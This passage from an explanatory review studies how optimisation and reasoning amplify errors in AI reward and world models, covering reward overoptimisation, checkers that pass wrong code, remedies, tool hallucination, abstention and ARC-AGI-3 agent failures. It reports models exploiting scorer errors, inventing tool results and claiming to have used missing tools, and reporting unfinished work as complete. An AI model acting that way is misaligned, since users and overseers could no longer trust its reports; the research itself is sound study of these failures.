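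Gao and colleagues did this with models from the GPT-3 series. Because human judgements are expensive, they let one large reward model stand in for people and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used them to select answers. As N grew, the gold reward rose and then fell, following the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the answers away from those the model would normally give. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. The coefficient α sets the initial gain, β sets how fast the gain erodes, and the reward peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of N up to 1,000 and then tested its predictions with N up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the damage.

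If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold reward would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers long after the extra length has stopped helping.

Gao and colleagues also compared two answer-writing models, one five times the size of the other. The larger model started better and gained less from selection, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance d, and the gap between predicted and gold reward was almost identical. In this experiment, the more capable model did not exploit the scorer's errors more. However, two model sizes are weak evidence for a general rule, and Gao and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold once models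 can deliberately manipulate a scorer.

Heavy tails probably don't explain the fall. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails, so they suspect that errors and true quality are related. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that gold rewards also depart from a normal distribution, particularly in the tails. In its experiments, the peak gain grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that quantity by only 40%, so adding data increases the peak gain slowly.

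The rise and fall also appears on problems with definite answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first improved and then declined as N increased. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this pattern inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. The pattern can't be inevitable for every kind of error, since the real result keeps improving in the example with normal errors.

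### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Some systems keep generating answers until one passes a check, such as a set of tests for a computer program, instead of ranking them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what happens when the check is imperfect. They had language models write at least 200 solutions to each problem in a programming benchmark. They used the benchmark's original tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to determine which solutions were correct. One solution was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

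More attempts can't make the checker better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so accuracy can't exceed the share of passing solutions that are correct. That share was lower for weaker models, and some of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

Whether extra attempts do harm depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Stroebl and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct solution, 0 for giving up, and a penalty for a wrong solution that passed. Trying again never hurt when there was no penalty, but with a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. The system solves the easy problems in the first few attempts, leaving hard ones, where a solution that passes is more likely to be wrong. For an agent that can spend money or delete records, a penalty is more realistic than a score of zero.

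*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result, that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. The two findings may be compatible, because they seem to concern different rates. Suppose a weak model gets 30 of 100 answers right and 10% of its wrong answers pass. The checker then accepts 37 answers, of which 7 (19%) are wrong. If a strong model gets 90 right and 30% of its wrong answers pass, the checker accepts 93, of which 3 (3%) are wrong. The stronger model is more reliable overall, but its wrong answers are more likely to pass. The paper advises remeasuring a checker's error rates whenever the model that writes the answers changes.

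### Remedies and what they cost

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate with Bayesian methods, which combine it with what was plausible beforehand. In the example with normal errors, this means halving every prediction. That removes the overestimate, but the agent still makes the same choice because the order is unchanged. The choice changes only if some predictions are less reliable than others. A prediction of 4 whose error has a standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 2, while a prediction of 6 with an error standard deviation of 3 shrinks to 0.6, so the agent should take the first option. This adjustment requires knowing how large the errors are. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports that a modern version, evaluated at Meta, reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

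Another approach is to penalise uncertain predictions. The agent ranks options by U − λs, where s is the model's estimate of its own error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with rare large errors, suppose s is 10 for unfamiliar options and 0 for the rest. With λ = 1, the unfamiliar options score 0, and the best of 1,000 delivers about 3.24 instead of nothing. *From Curiosity to Caution* applied a pessimistic selection rule to the mathematics problems, and accuracy kept improving as N grew. However, a pessimistic agent also passes over unfamiliar options that are good. If it never tries them, it gathers no data that could correct the model.

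Averaging several models helps when their errors differ. Averaging four models with independent normal errors cuts the error variance to a quarter, and the option they rate highest out of 1,000 then delivers 2.90 on average instead of 2.29, but the developer has to train and run all four. Disagreement between the models can also serve as the estimate s in an uncertainty penalty.

Developers can also keep the agent's behaviour close to what the model has seen. When they train a language model against a reward model, they commonly subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited the damage but did not improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty offers no guarantee if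 errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can behave almost exactly like the original but, very rarely, produce an output with an enormous mistaken score, so its average score can be arbitrarily high while its KL divergence stays close to zero.

Arumugam and colleagues instead made it harder for a plan to fit the model's mistakes. Their planner assumes that a fraction ε of its actions will be random. A shop agent that expects to forget some orders has a reason to keep spare stock, which would also protect it from late deliveries. In small random problems like those of Jiang and colleagues, a moderate ε worked best, and the best value fell as the model got more data. Assuming too much randomness makes the agent give up precise plans that would have worked.

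Most of these remedies fail when the model is confidently wrong. An uncertainty penalty does nothing if s is zero for the options that the model overrates. Averaging doesn't help either if all the models share the error. Four delivery models trained on records from before the supplier moved its warehouse will all predict two days, and their agreement will look like evidence. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns of a similar problem with language models that act as judges: when they have the same blind spots, adding more judges can make a wrong answer more likely to get through. If each judge has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of three accepts it 65% of the time and a majority of eleven 75%.

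Staying close to familiar data doesn't help with the warehouse either, because two-day deliveries are what the data contain. Randomness helped in the *Doom* simulator because the network had learned to generate fireballs, and a higher temperature made it generate them more often. If the training episodes had contained no fireballs, raising the temperature would not have taught the controller to dodge them.

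## Does training language models to reason make them invent more about their environment?

In the cases so far, the world model's errors predated the agent's reasoning. Training a language model to reason can also add new errors, because it changes the model's weights. This isn't strictly amplification, since the flaw doesn't stay fixed. But the user faces a similar problem, because a more capable reasoner may have a less accurate picture of its surroundings.

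Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested this by measuring *tool hallucination*, which means calling a tool that does not exist or using an irrelevant tool as if it could do the job. Suppose the shop agent can send email and count stock but can't track lorries. If it calls a tool named "track_delivery", its world model contains an action that the environment doesn't offer. Most systems would return an error, and the agent could learn from it. Making up the tool's reply as well, and reporting that the lorry will arrive on Tuesday, is worse because the agent then plans from an observation that never happened. If the agent uses the stock counter to find the lorry, the action exists, but the agent is wrong about what it does.

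### Two tests with missing tools

Yin and colleagues selected 296 tools from an existing safety benchmark, covering areas such as web search, transport, payments and healthcare, and used ChatGPT-4o to write two requests for each. In the no-tool test, the request names the tool, but the model has no tools. One request was to find the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant with a tool called "get_restaurant_address". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville.

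In the irrelevant-tool test, the request describes a task without naming a tool, and the only available tool can't do it. For example, the model might be asked about the weather and given only a calculator. Reviewers removed requests that a model could partly answer from memory, so the only correct response in either test is to say that the necessary tool is missing. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the responses.

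The table gives the percentage of responses that contained an invention. In the first two rows, the reasoning version was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 (distillation). The Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B rows each compare one model with thinking switched on and off. The remaining rows compare separately trained versions.

| Model | No tool: standard | No tool: reasoning | Irrelevant tool: standard | Irrelevant tool: reasoning |
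|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 | 74.3 | 54.7 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5 | 96.3 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 5.4 | 36.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1 | 8.8 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.7 | 6.1 | 23.3 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 10.8 | 17.6 | 33.8 | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 | 21.3 |

The reasoning version did worse in all 16 comparisons. Some of the gaps are small, such as Qwen3-8B's in the no-tool test, where the reasoning version had 16 inventions and the other version had 12. That difference could easily be chance, but chance alone would rarely make the reasoning version worse for all eight models. The increase was 2 to 9 percentage points for the three largest models, compared with 24 and 40 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

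In the no-tool test, the user's request implies that the tool exists, so a model that goes along with it may be deferring to the user rather than mistaken about its tools. The irrelevant-tool test avoids this problem, but its instructions describe at length how to call tools and never mention that none might fit. That may help explain why the rates are higher on that test.

### How much of the rise comes from thinking?

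Practice in calling tools might teach a model to call them too eagerly, but it can't be the whole explanation for the rise in invention. Yin and colleagues checked this by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, which involve no tools. As the model's accuracy rose, so did its rate of invention on both tests.

They also ran a matched experiment on SynTool, a set of artificial tasks that a model solves by combining several tools. They trained the same starting model twice, with the same data, reward and settings. In one run, the model had to write out its reasoning before it acted, while in the other it called tools directly. The table shows both runs and two attempts to repair the model that had learned to reason first. The reward measures success on SynTool tasks.

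| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Task reward | Invention, no tool | Invention, irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.22 | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Trained without thinking | 0.28 | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained with thinking, then on preferences | 0.34 | 55.8% | 71.4% |
| Trained with thinking, warned in the prompt | 0.44 | 87.5% | 98.9% |
| Trained with thinking | 0.45 | 90.2% | 100.0% |

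Training raised invention in the no-tool test by about 7 points without thinking and by 55 points with thinking. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with the reasoning step rather than with reinforcement learning in general. They also rule out a general decline in following instructions. The model's score on one test of that ability fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, and its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

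However, the model that thought first also learned the task much better. Its reward rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the other model. If invention rose in proportion to reward, a gain of 0.23 would bring the rate to about 60%, leaving 30 points that thinking might explain. But the relationship may not be proportional. Across the five versions, invention always increases with reward, and it increases faster at higher rewards. The same pattern would appear if invention depended only on how well the model had learned its task. Comparing the two runs at equal reward would help to separate the explanations. For example, the finished model that didn't think could be compared with an early version of the thinking model, saved when its reward was 0.28.

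The training tasks matter too. Every SynTool task comes with tools that can solve it, and GSM8K problems have answers, so a model trained on either set never earns a reward for saying that a task is impossible. Throughout the SynTool training, the model was right to assume that a suitable tool existed, and this assumption became wrong only in the test.

Yin and colleagues looked for a mechanism by comparing each model's internal activity before and after training, using a similarity index where 1 means identical. After the mathematics training, similarity stayed above 0.9 on mathematics questions but fell below 0.75 in some layers on requests for tools. This suggests that reasoning training disturbs how the model handles tools as a side effect. But in the model trained on SynTool, activity shifted by similar amounts on tool tasks and mathematics questions, even though this model invented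 tools in 90% of no-tool cases. The evidence doesn't yet explain why tool use in particular should get worse, and Yin and colleagues say they don't have a complete causal account.

Neither attempted fix worked well. Telling the model not to use any tool that the prompt did not provide lowered invention by less than 3 points. The other fix was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. In the better responses, the model called the tool if it was available and admitted that it was missing if not. This reversed about 60% of the increase in the no-tool test, but the model lost about half of the reward it had gained from training.

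Yin and colleagues tested only two repairs on one small model, both applied after the original training had finished. That is too little evidence for their conclusion that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes an agent less useful. The tests also cover only a single step. In a longer task, an error message might correct the agent, or an invented result might cause errors in every later step. They checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand and mostly agreed with them, but they give no error rate.

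### Invented facts and missing information

The worry that training models to reason makes them invent more became prominent in April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a safety report on two new reasoning models. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 answered 59% correctly and hallucinated on 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for the earlier o1. On SimpleQA, a broader set of factual questions, the hallucination rates were closer, at 51% for o3 and 44% for o1.

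OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, so it produced more correct ones as well as more false ones. If both PersonQA rates are shares of all the questions, o3 attempted 29 more questions out of every 100 than o1, with 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because o1 was already a reasoning model and the two may have differed in many other ways. OpenAI said the cause needed more research.

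Unanswerable questions give a cleaner test, because the only thing to measure is whether the model declines to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary detail. For example, a user states the dose per kilogram of a dog's medicine and asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't mention its weight. A model abstains if it says it doesn't know, points out the problem or asks for the missing information.

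Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science questions, where the reasoning models had the most training. The models often made up the missing information and then gave a definite answer. A language model judged these answers too, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

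Another of their experiments varied how long a model reasoned without changing its weights. They cut off the reasoning of s1.1, a model with 32 billion parameters, at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) and made it answer. With more reasoning, accuracy on answerable questions improved, but abstention did not improve on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and got worse on another. The improvement on answerable questions shows that longer reasoning was not harmful in general. A second open model showed the same trend, but varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

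The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have an internal sense of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. In those cases, the model's picture of the situation may be accurate, and the fault lies in how it handles its doubt. So a model that invents a tool may not believe the tool exists. This affects the choice of remedy, because giving a model better information won't help if it already has that information and doesn't act on it.

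### Rewards for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival explanation that doesn't depend on reasoning. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with only a 1% chance of being right therefore scores better on average by guessing than by saying "I don't know", so training models to score well on such tests encourages them to guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine scored answers simply as right or wrong.

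They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For a model whose answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 3 points on average by answering, so it should decline. Under ordinary scoring, it would gain 0.6. Search doesn't remove the incentive, since guessing still pays when a search finds nothing.

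On this account, reasoning can prevent some inventions. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the letters and counted one. Reasoning helps here because the model can work out the answer from the question, but it can't supply a stranger's birthday that the model never learned. A missing tool is more like the letter count, because the model could discover the problem by checking its instructions. That makes it more likely that the models in the tool tests were able to notice a missing tool but that training had given them no reason to stop.

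In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four small open models to reason through competition mathematics, and varied what they rewarded. When every training problem had an answer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from declining 30% of unanswerable word problems to declining 8%. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable and only "I don't know" earned a reward on those, it declined 85%.

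In one of their examples, the task is to find the number erased from a set of consecutive whole numbers, given that the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original problem stated that the numbers start at 1, but the altered version leaves this out, which means many sets fit. The ordinarily trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The model trained with unanswerable problems also reasoned at length, but it worked out that the erased number could not be determined and answered "I don't know".

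Accuracy fell less than with the preference training that Yin and colleagues tried. For the same model, it fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K. Most losses across the four models were no larger, and the biggest was 10 points, on a test with only 40 problems. But a specialist mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters barely changed when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, and needed 30%. The results also don't show whether the models became too cautious about facts. After the new training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, but all the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical, so a model that refused nearly every factual question would get the same score.

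These results support the reward explanation, since the trained models still reasoned but invented far less. They don't rule out that thinking also contributes. Kirichenko and colleagues found that more thinking could reduce abstention even when the weights, and so the effects of past rewards, stayed the same. Plausibly, rewards make a model prefer to answer, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to build an answer that looks justified. This also fits the matched experiment, in which both runs rewarded solving tasks and never rewarded declining, but the model that could think responded much more strongly to the reward.

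### Models of 2026

More recent models invent less on their developers' own tests. The Next Web (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2%. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, Astra was also much less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to report unfinished work as complete. This measure is more relevant to agents than factual recall because it concerns the results of their own actions.

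Anthropic's results have moved in the same direction. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the company's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model an honesty rate of 80.0% on questions with false premises, Claude Opus 4.6 76.0%, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 56.7%. Anthropic also tests whether its models claim to have tools they were not given, which is similar to the no-tool test.

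Independent measurements vary more. Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge that reports a hallucination rate, the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it doesn't answer correctly. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting had the best accuracy recorded on the test, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore gave about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions. According to Zieminski's newsletter about GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 has the lowest hallucination rate, 17%, because it abstains more often. Current models can thus differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer, and the most accurate model may be among those that guess most often.

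Several of the strongest models of 2026 invent less than the models before them, so the link between reasoning and invention has weakened across generations. That doesn't show that the causal effect of reasoning has disappeared or reversed, because new models also differ from old ones in their data, rewards and safety training, and better training could be hiding the effect. None of these 2026 figures comes from comparing a single model at different levels of thinking. Yin and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues did make that comparison, but they used models that newer ones have since overtaken.

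## Do agents that reason better notice and repair a wrong world model?

The shop example kept the flaw fixed by having the agent expect two-day deliveries all month, even though every lorry came three days late. A real agent can learn from a late lorry. If stronger reasoning helps the agent learn sooner, it could do more harm at first but less over time.

### The steps of repair

An agent repairs its world model in five steps. It makes a prediction, notices that the result differs, identifies the wrong assumption, tests a replacement, and uses the new belief in later decisions. Suppose the shop agent orders a batch on day 9 and expects it on the morning of day 11. It has to check the shelf that morning and compare the result with its prediction. An empty shelf could mean that the supplier is slow, the order never went through, or someone put the goods in the wrong place. The agent could ask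 the supplier when the batch left, then time the next delivery. If that delivery takes five days, the agent has to record the new delivery time where its next plan will use it.

Reasoning should help most with blaming and testing, where the agent must work out what each explanation implies. But a result can decide between two explanations only if they predict it with different probabilities. Bayes' rule makes this exact for two theories, A and B:

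odds of A over B after the result = odds before × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

Suppose an agent finds an empty shelf and considers two explanations: this supplier always takes five days, or a storm delayed this one lorry. Both predict today's empty shelf equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them stay the same however long the agent thinks. The timing of the next delivery in good weather would show which is right.

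### Planning instead of looking

An agent can't notice a failed prediction if it never looks at the result. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied agents that fix real bugs in software projects. They defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. Some agents wrote ever longer plans and carried out little of them. Others issued several actions at once, even though each depended on the success of the one before it. Still others stopped early because they relied on their prediction of the outcome instead of checking it.

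A language model read 3,908 records of bug-fixing attempts by 19 models and scored each from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without seeing whether the fix had worked. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and the others 2.2. (The paper's text describes the difference as nearly threefold, but these averages give a ratio of about 1.6.) Models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 percentage points lower among the others.

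Repeated failure may instead cause an agent to fall back on its own reasoning, which Cuadron and colleagues suspect happens with small models. One of their results partly addresses this problem. When they took two attempts by OpenAI's o1 at each bug, at low reasoning effort, and kept the one with the lower overthinking score, the success rate rose from 21.0% to 27.3%. The difficulty of the bug can't explain that gain, because both attempts were at the same bug, but early mistakes in an attempt could still have led to more overthinking later.

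Within a single model, more reasoning did not come with more overthinking. At high reasoning effort, o1 had an average overthinking score of 2.4 and fixed 29.1% of the bugs, compared with 2.8 and 21.0% at low effort. The difference in overthinking is small relative to the spread of the scores, but it is consistent with more reasoning helping repair. How o1 called its tools seemed to matter more. When it used a built-in interface instead of writing commands as text, it fixed 47.7% of the bugs and its overthinking score fell to 1.1. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the interface explains all of this improvement, because it raised o1's score on another test of tool use only from 36% to 41%.

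### Thinking longer without new evidence

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In the task most like forecasting with a world model, a language model predicts a student's grade from details such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Hours of study are the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. When asked to reason longer, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini also got worse, but Qwen3-32B improved and results for other models were mixed.

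The drift largely disappeared when the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their real grades. The models then looked for similar students and used their grades as a guide. So extra reasoning did harm mainly when a model had no data to check its assumptions against.

In another task, models had to count the fruits when a user had an apple and an orange, but the prompt also included irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek-R1 got 70% right in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. Some questions imitated a famous puzzle. One described the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but the models only had to say how many rooms there were. They often recognised the birthday paradox and applied its solution, which was irrelevant to the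 question. OpenAI's o3 did better when extra distractors made the puzzle harder to recognise. The models had mistaken the question for a familiar one and did not go back to check that assumption, so they failed to repair the error.

Some of the long answers behind the DeepSeek-R1 figures may be long because the model was already confused. Gema and colleagues let the model choose how long to reason, then ranked five answers to each question by length. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell with length when models chose their own length, and the longest answers were full of second-guessing. Results were mixed when the experimenters set the length. Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to provoke the problem, and found no such fall on standard arithmetic tests. The tasks show how reasoning can strengthen a wrong assumption, but the models could not act, so the tasks do not test whether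 a surprising result would have corrected it.

### Getting stuck with a correct world model

Agents can also fail to recover from a mistake when their world model is correct. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents answered questions by moving through a network of linked facts, for example from a film to its director to the director's birthplace. The experimenters supplied the true result of every possible move, so the world model had no errors. They also planted traps, which were moves that looked good at first but led away from the answer.

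| Method | Takes the trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovers after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best-looking next move | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Keep several of the best-looking paths | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Look a few steps ahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

FLARE, Wang and colleagues' own method, simulates paths three moves long, uses their outcomes to revise its estimate of the first move, makes only that move, and then plans again. All the methods did equally well when the experimenters forced them to make the right first move, and all failed when forced to start with the trap, so the choice of first move caused most of the difference between them.

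An agent that persists with a bad course of action may therefore seem to be keeping a wrong world model when the real problem is how it chooses actions. Studies of repair also need the control run in which the agent has a correct model.

Planning ahead also made recovery more than five times as likely, though most agents still did not recover. But every simulated path followed the true rules. Wang and colleagues prove that in some environments even one step of lookahead finds the best outcome, while any method that judges moves by their immediate appeal gets nothing. Their proof also assumes that the lookahead uses the true dynamics. With a wrong model, looking ahead could just as easily lead the agent into a trap.

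### Systematic and random error

If one wrong belief lies behind an agent's mistakes, the agent should tend to make the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent the errors of language models are. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is systematic error, the distance between the average answer and the truth. Variance is random error, measured by how widely the answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. For multiple-choice questions, they use a version of the formula that works on probabilities.

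Suppose deliveries take five days and the shop agent forecasts one, two and three days in three separate runs. The average forecast is three days too short, so the squared bias is 9. The variance is 0.67, so random variation accounts for 7% of the mean squared error. Averaging more runs, like averaging several world models, would remove only this random part. In a test on o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged.

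In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, errors varied more from run to run the longer the models reasoned or acted. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty did not fully explain the pattern. Among answers to the same question, random variation made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, though accuracy was about the same.

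This seems to count against the idea that long reasoning hardens a single false belief, which would make the errors more alike, but the random share can also rise because the systematic part shrinks. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and the variance stays at 1, the random share rises from 10% to 50%, although the model is no more erratic.

Errors that vary between runs can also come from an agent that never revises its beliefs within a run. For example, the shop agent might decide that deliveries take two days in one run, five in another and eight in a third, and stick to each estimate. If deliveries actually take five days, the average estimate is correct, so the formula counts all the error as random, even though the agent held a false belief to the end of two runs. Detecting this entrenchment requires following the agent's beliefs through a run as evidence comes in, whereas Hägele and colleagues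 compared outcomes between runs.

Hägele and colleagues' results for reasoning budgets are better evidence about cause, because the experimenters set the budget. A larger budget improved accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced the random share of error. The researchers suggest that a larger budget may give a model more chance to backtrack and correct itself, though developers don't publish how these budgets work. As with the logic puzzles, long answers looked worse when the model reasoned at length on its own than when it was asked to think more.

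### Games with unstated rules

Unlike these experiments, the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) requires an agent to discover hidden rules by acting. The agent plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions or a stated goal. It has to explore, build a model that predicts the effects of its actions, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. At least two people without special training solved each of the 135 games.

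The score depends on efficiency as well as success. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score falls with the square of the number of actions, so an agent that takes twice as many actions gets about a quarter of the credit. Actions spent on experiments therefore lower the score, and a very low score can come from slow learning as well as from no learning. The paper also argues that perception affects the results more than planning does. If an agent misreads the grid, it compares its prediction with something that didn't happen and bases the later steps of repair on that false observation.

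Early results on ARC-AGI-3 were poor. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. The foundation reviewed 160 recorded runs by the two models, along with their written reasoning, and identified three patterns of error. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes examples of each.

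The most common failure was to learn what an action does without learning how the game works. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one action turned a container, and by step 6 that another poured paint. But it never combined these effects into a theory it could test, and never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring to copy a target picture.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and wasted its actions on that theory. This resembles the birthday questions, except that here the model kept getting evidence against the analogy as it played.

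The third pattern was to treat a win as proof. In a game about matching and pushing shapes, Opus 4.7's theory was that clicking moved its character instantly to the target. This was false, but the first level was simple enough that the model still solved it in 37 actions. On the second level, it turned the theory into a rule to click each target to fill it, and it never recovered. The win was weak evidence for the theory, because a player who understood the game would have been about as likely to win. The model needed to try an action whose result would differ between the true theory and the false one.

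The two models tended to fail at different steps. Opus 4.7 settled early on a theory and kept to it, and in one game it spent its time following a progress bar that did not exist, much as other models had invented tools. GPT-5.5 considered more theories and was more likely to find the right one, but did not commit to it. In a game with mirrored movement, it noticed the mirroring and then went on to consider *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* and the Tower of Hanoi. Advice to "think harder" would not have suited both models, because Opus 4.7 needed to doubt its theory more, while GPT-5.5 needed to test an idea and act on it. However, the analysis does not compare the same model at different levels of reasoning, and a model's written reasoning may not match the process that chose its moves.

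Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July 2026, about four times the previous record, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard harness, the program that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's replays show Astra building working models of unfamiliar game mechanics. It kept notes on objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact notation, and built tools to help it play.

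The early failures were partly due to models losing what they had learned. Once a conversation passes 175,000 characters, the standard harness discards the oldest messages, which can include the observations from which a model learned a rule. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled, to 38.3%, with the model's earlier reasoning kept and old messages summarised instead of dropped. Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness with memory features designed by OpenAI. These comparisons use the same model with different memory, so they isolate the effect of memory better than any comparison between Astra and GPT-5.5. However, OpenAI ran the GPT-5.6 Sol test itself, outside the official set-up.

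The rise in scores shows that language-model agents can learn unstated rules by acting, and can do so without wasting many actions. The failures of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were therefore not a permanent limit of such agents. But the rise doesn't show that stronger reasoning caused the improvement, since the newer models also differ in their training and their use of memory. The scores also don't distinguish an agent that corrects a false theory from one that guesses right at the start. An experimenter could address both problems by running the same model at several levels of reasoning, changing a rule halfway through each game, and counting how many actions the agent takes to adapt.

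It is also easier to learn from mistakes in games than in most workplaces. The result of a move appears on the next turn, and a bad move loses little more than points. An agent running a shop may wait days to learn that an order was a mistake, and it spends money on every experiment.

### Why competent agents must have accurate models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) also gives a mathematical argument that an agent can't become good at many long tasks without an accurate world model. It assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and rules that never change. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. Each goal it is given is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between such sequences. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence.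 The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. With δ = 0.2, its chance must be at least 80% of the best possible.

The theorem says that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the environment's dynamics from its choices. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the probability inferred from the agent's choices, then for n greater than 1

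|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

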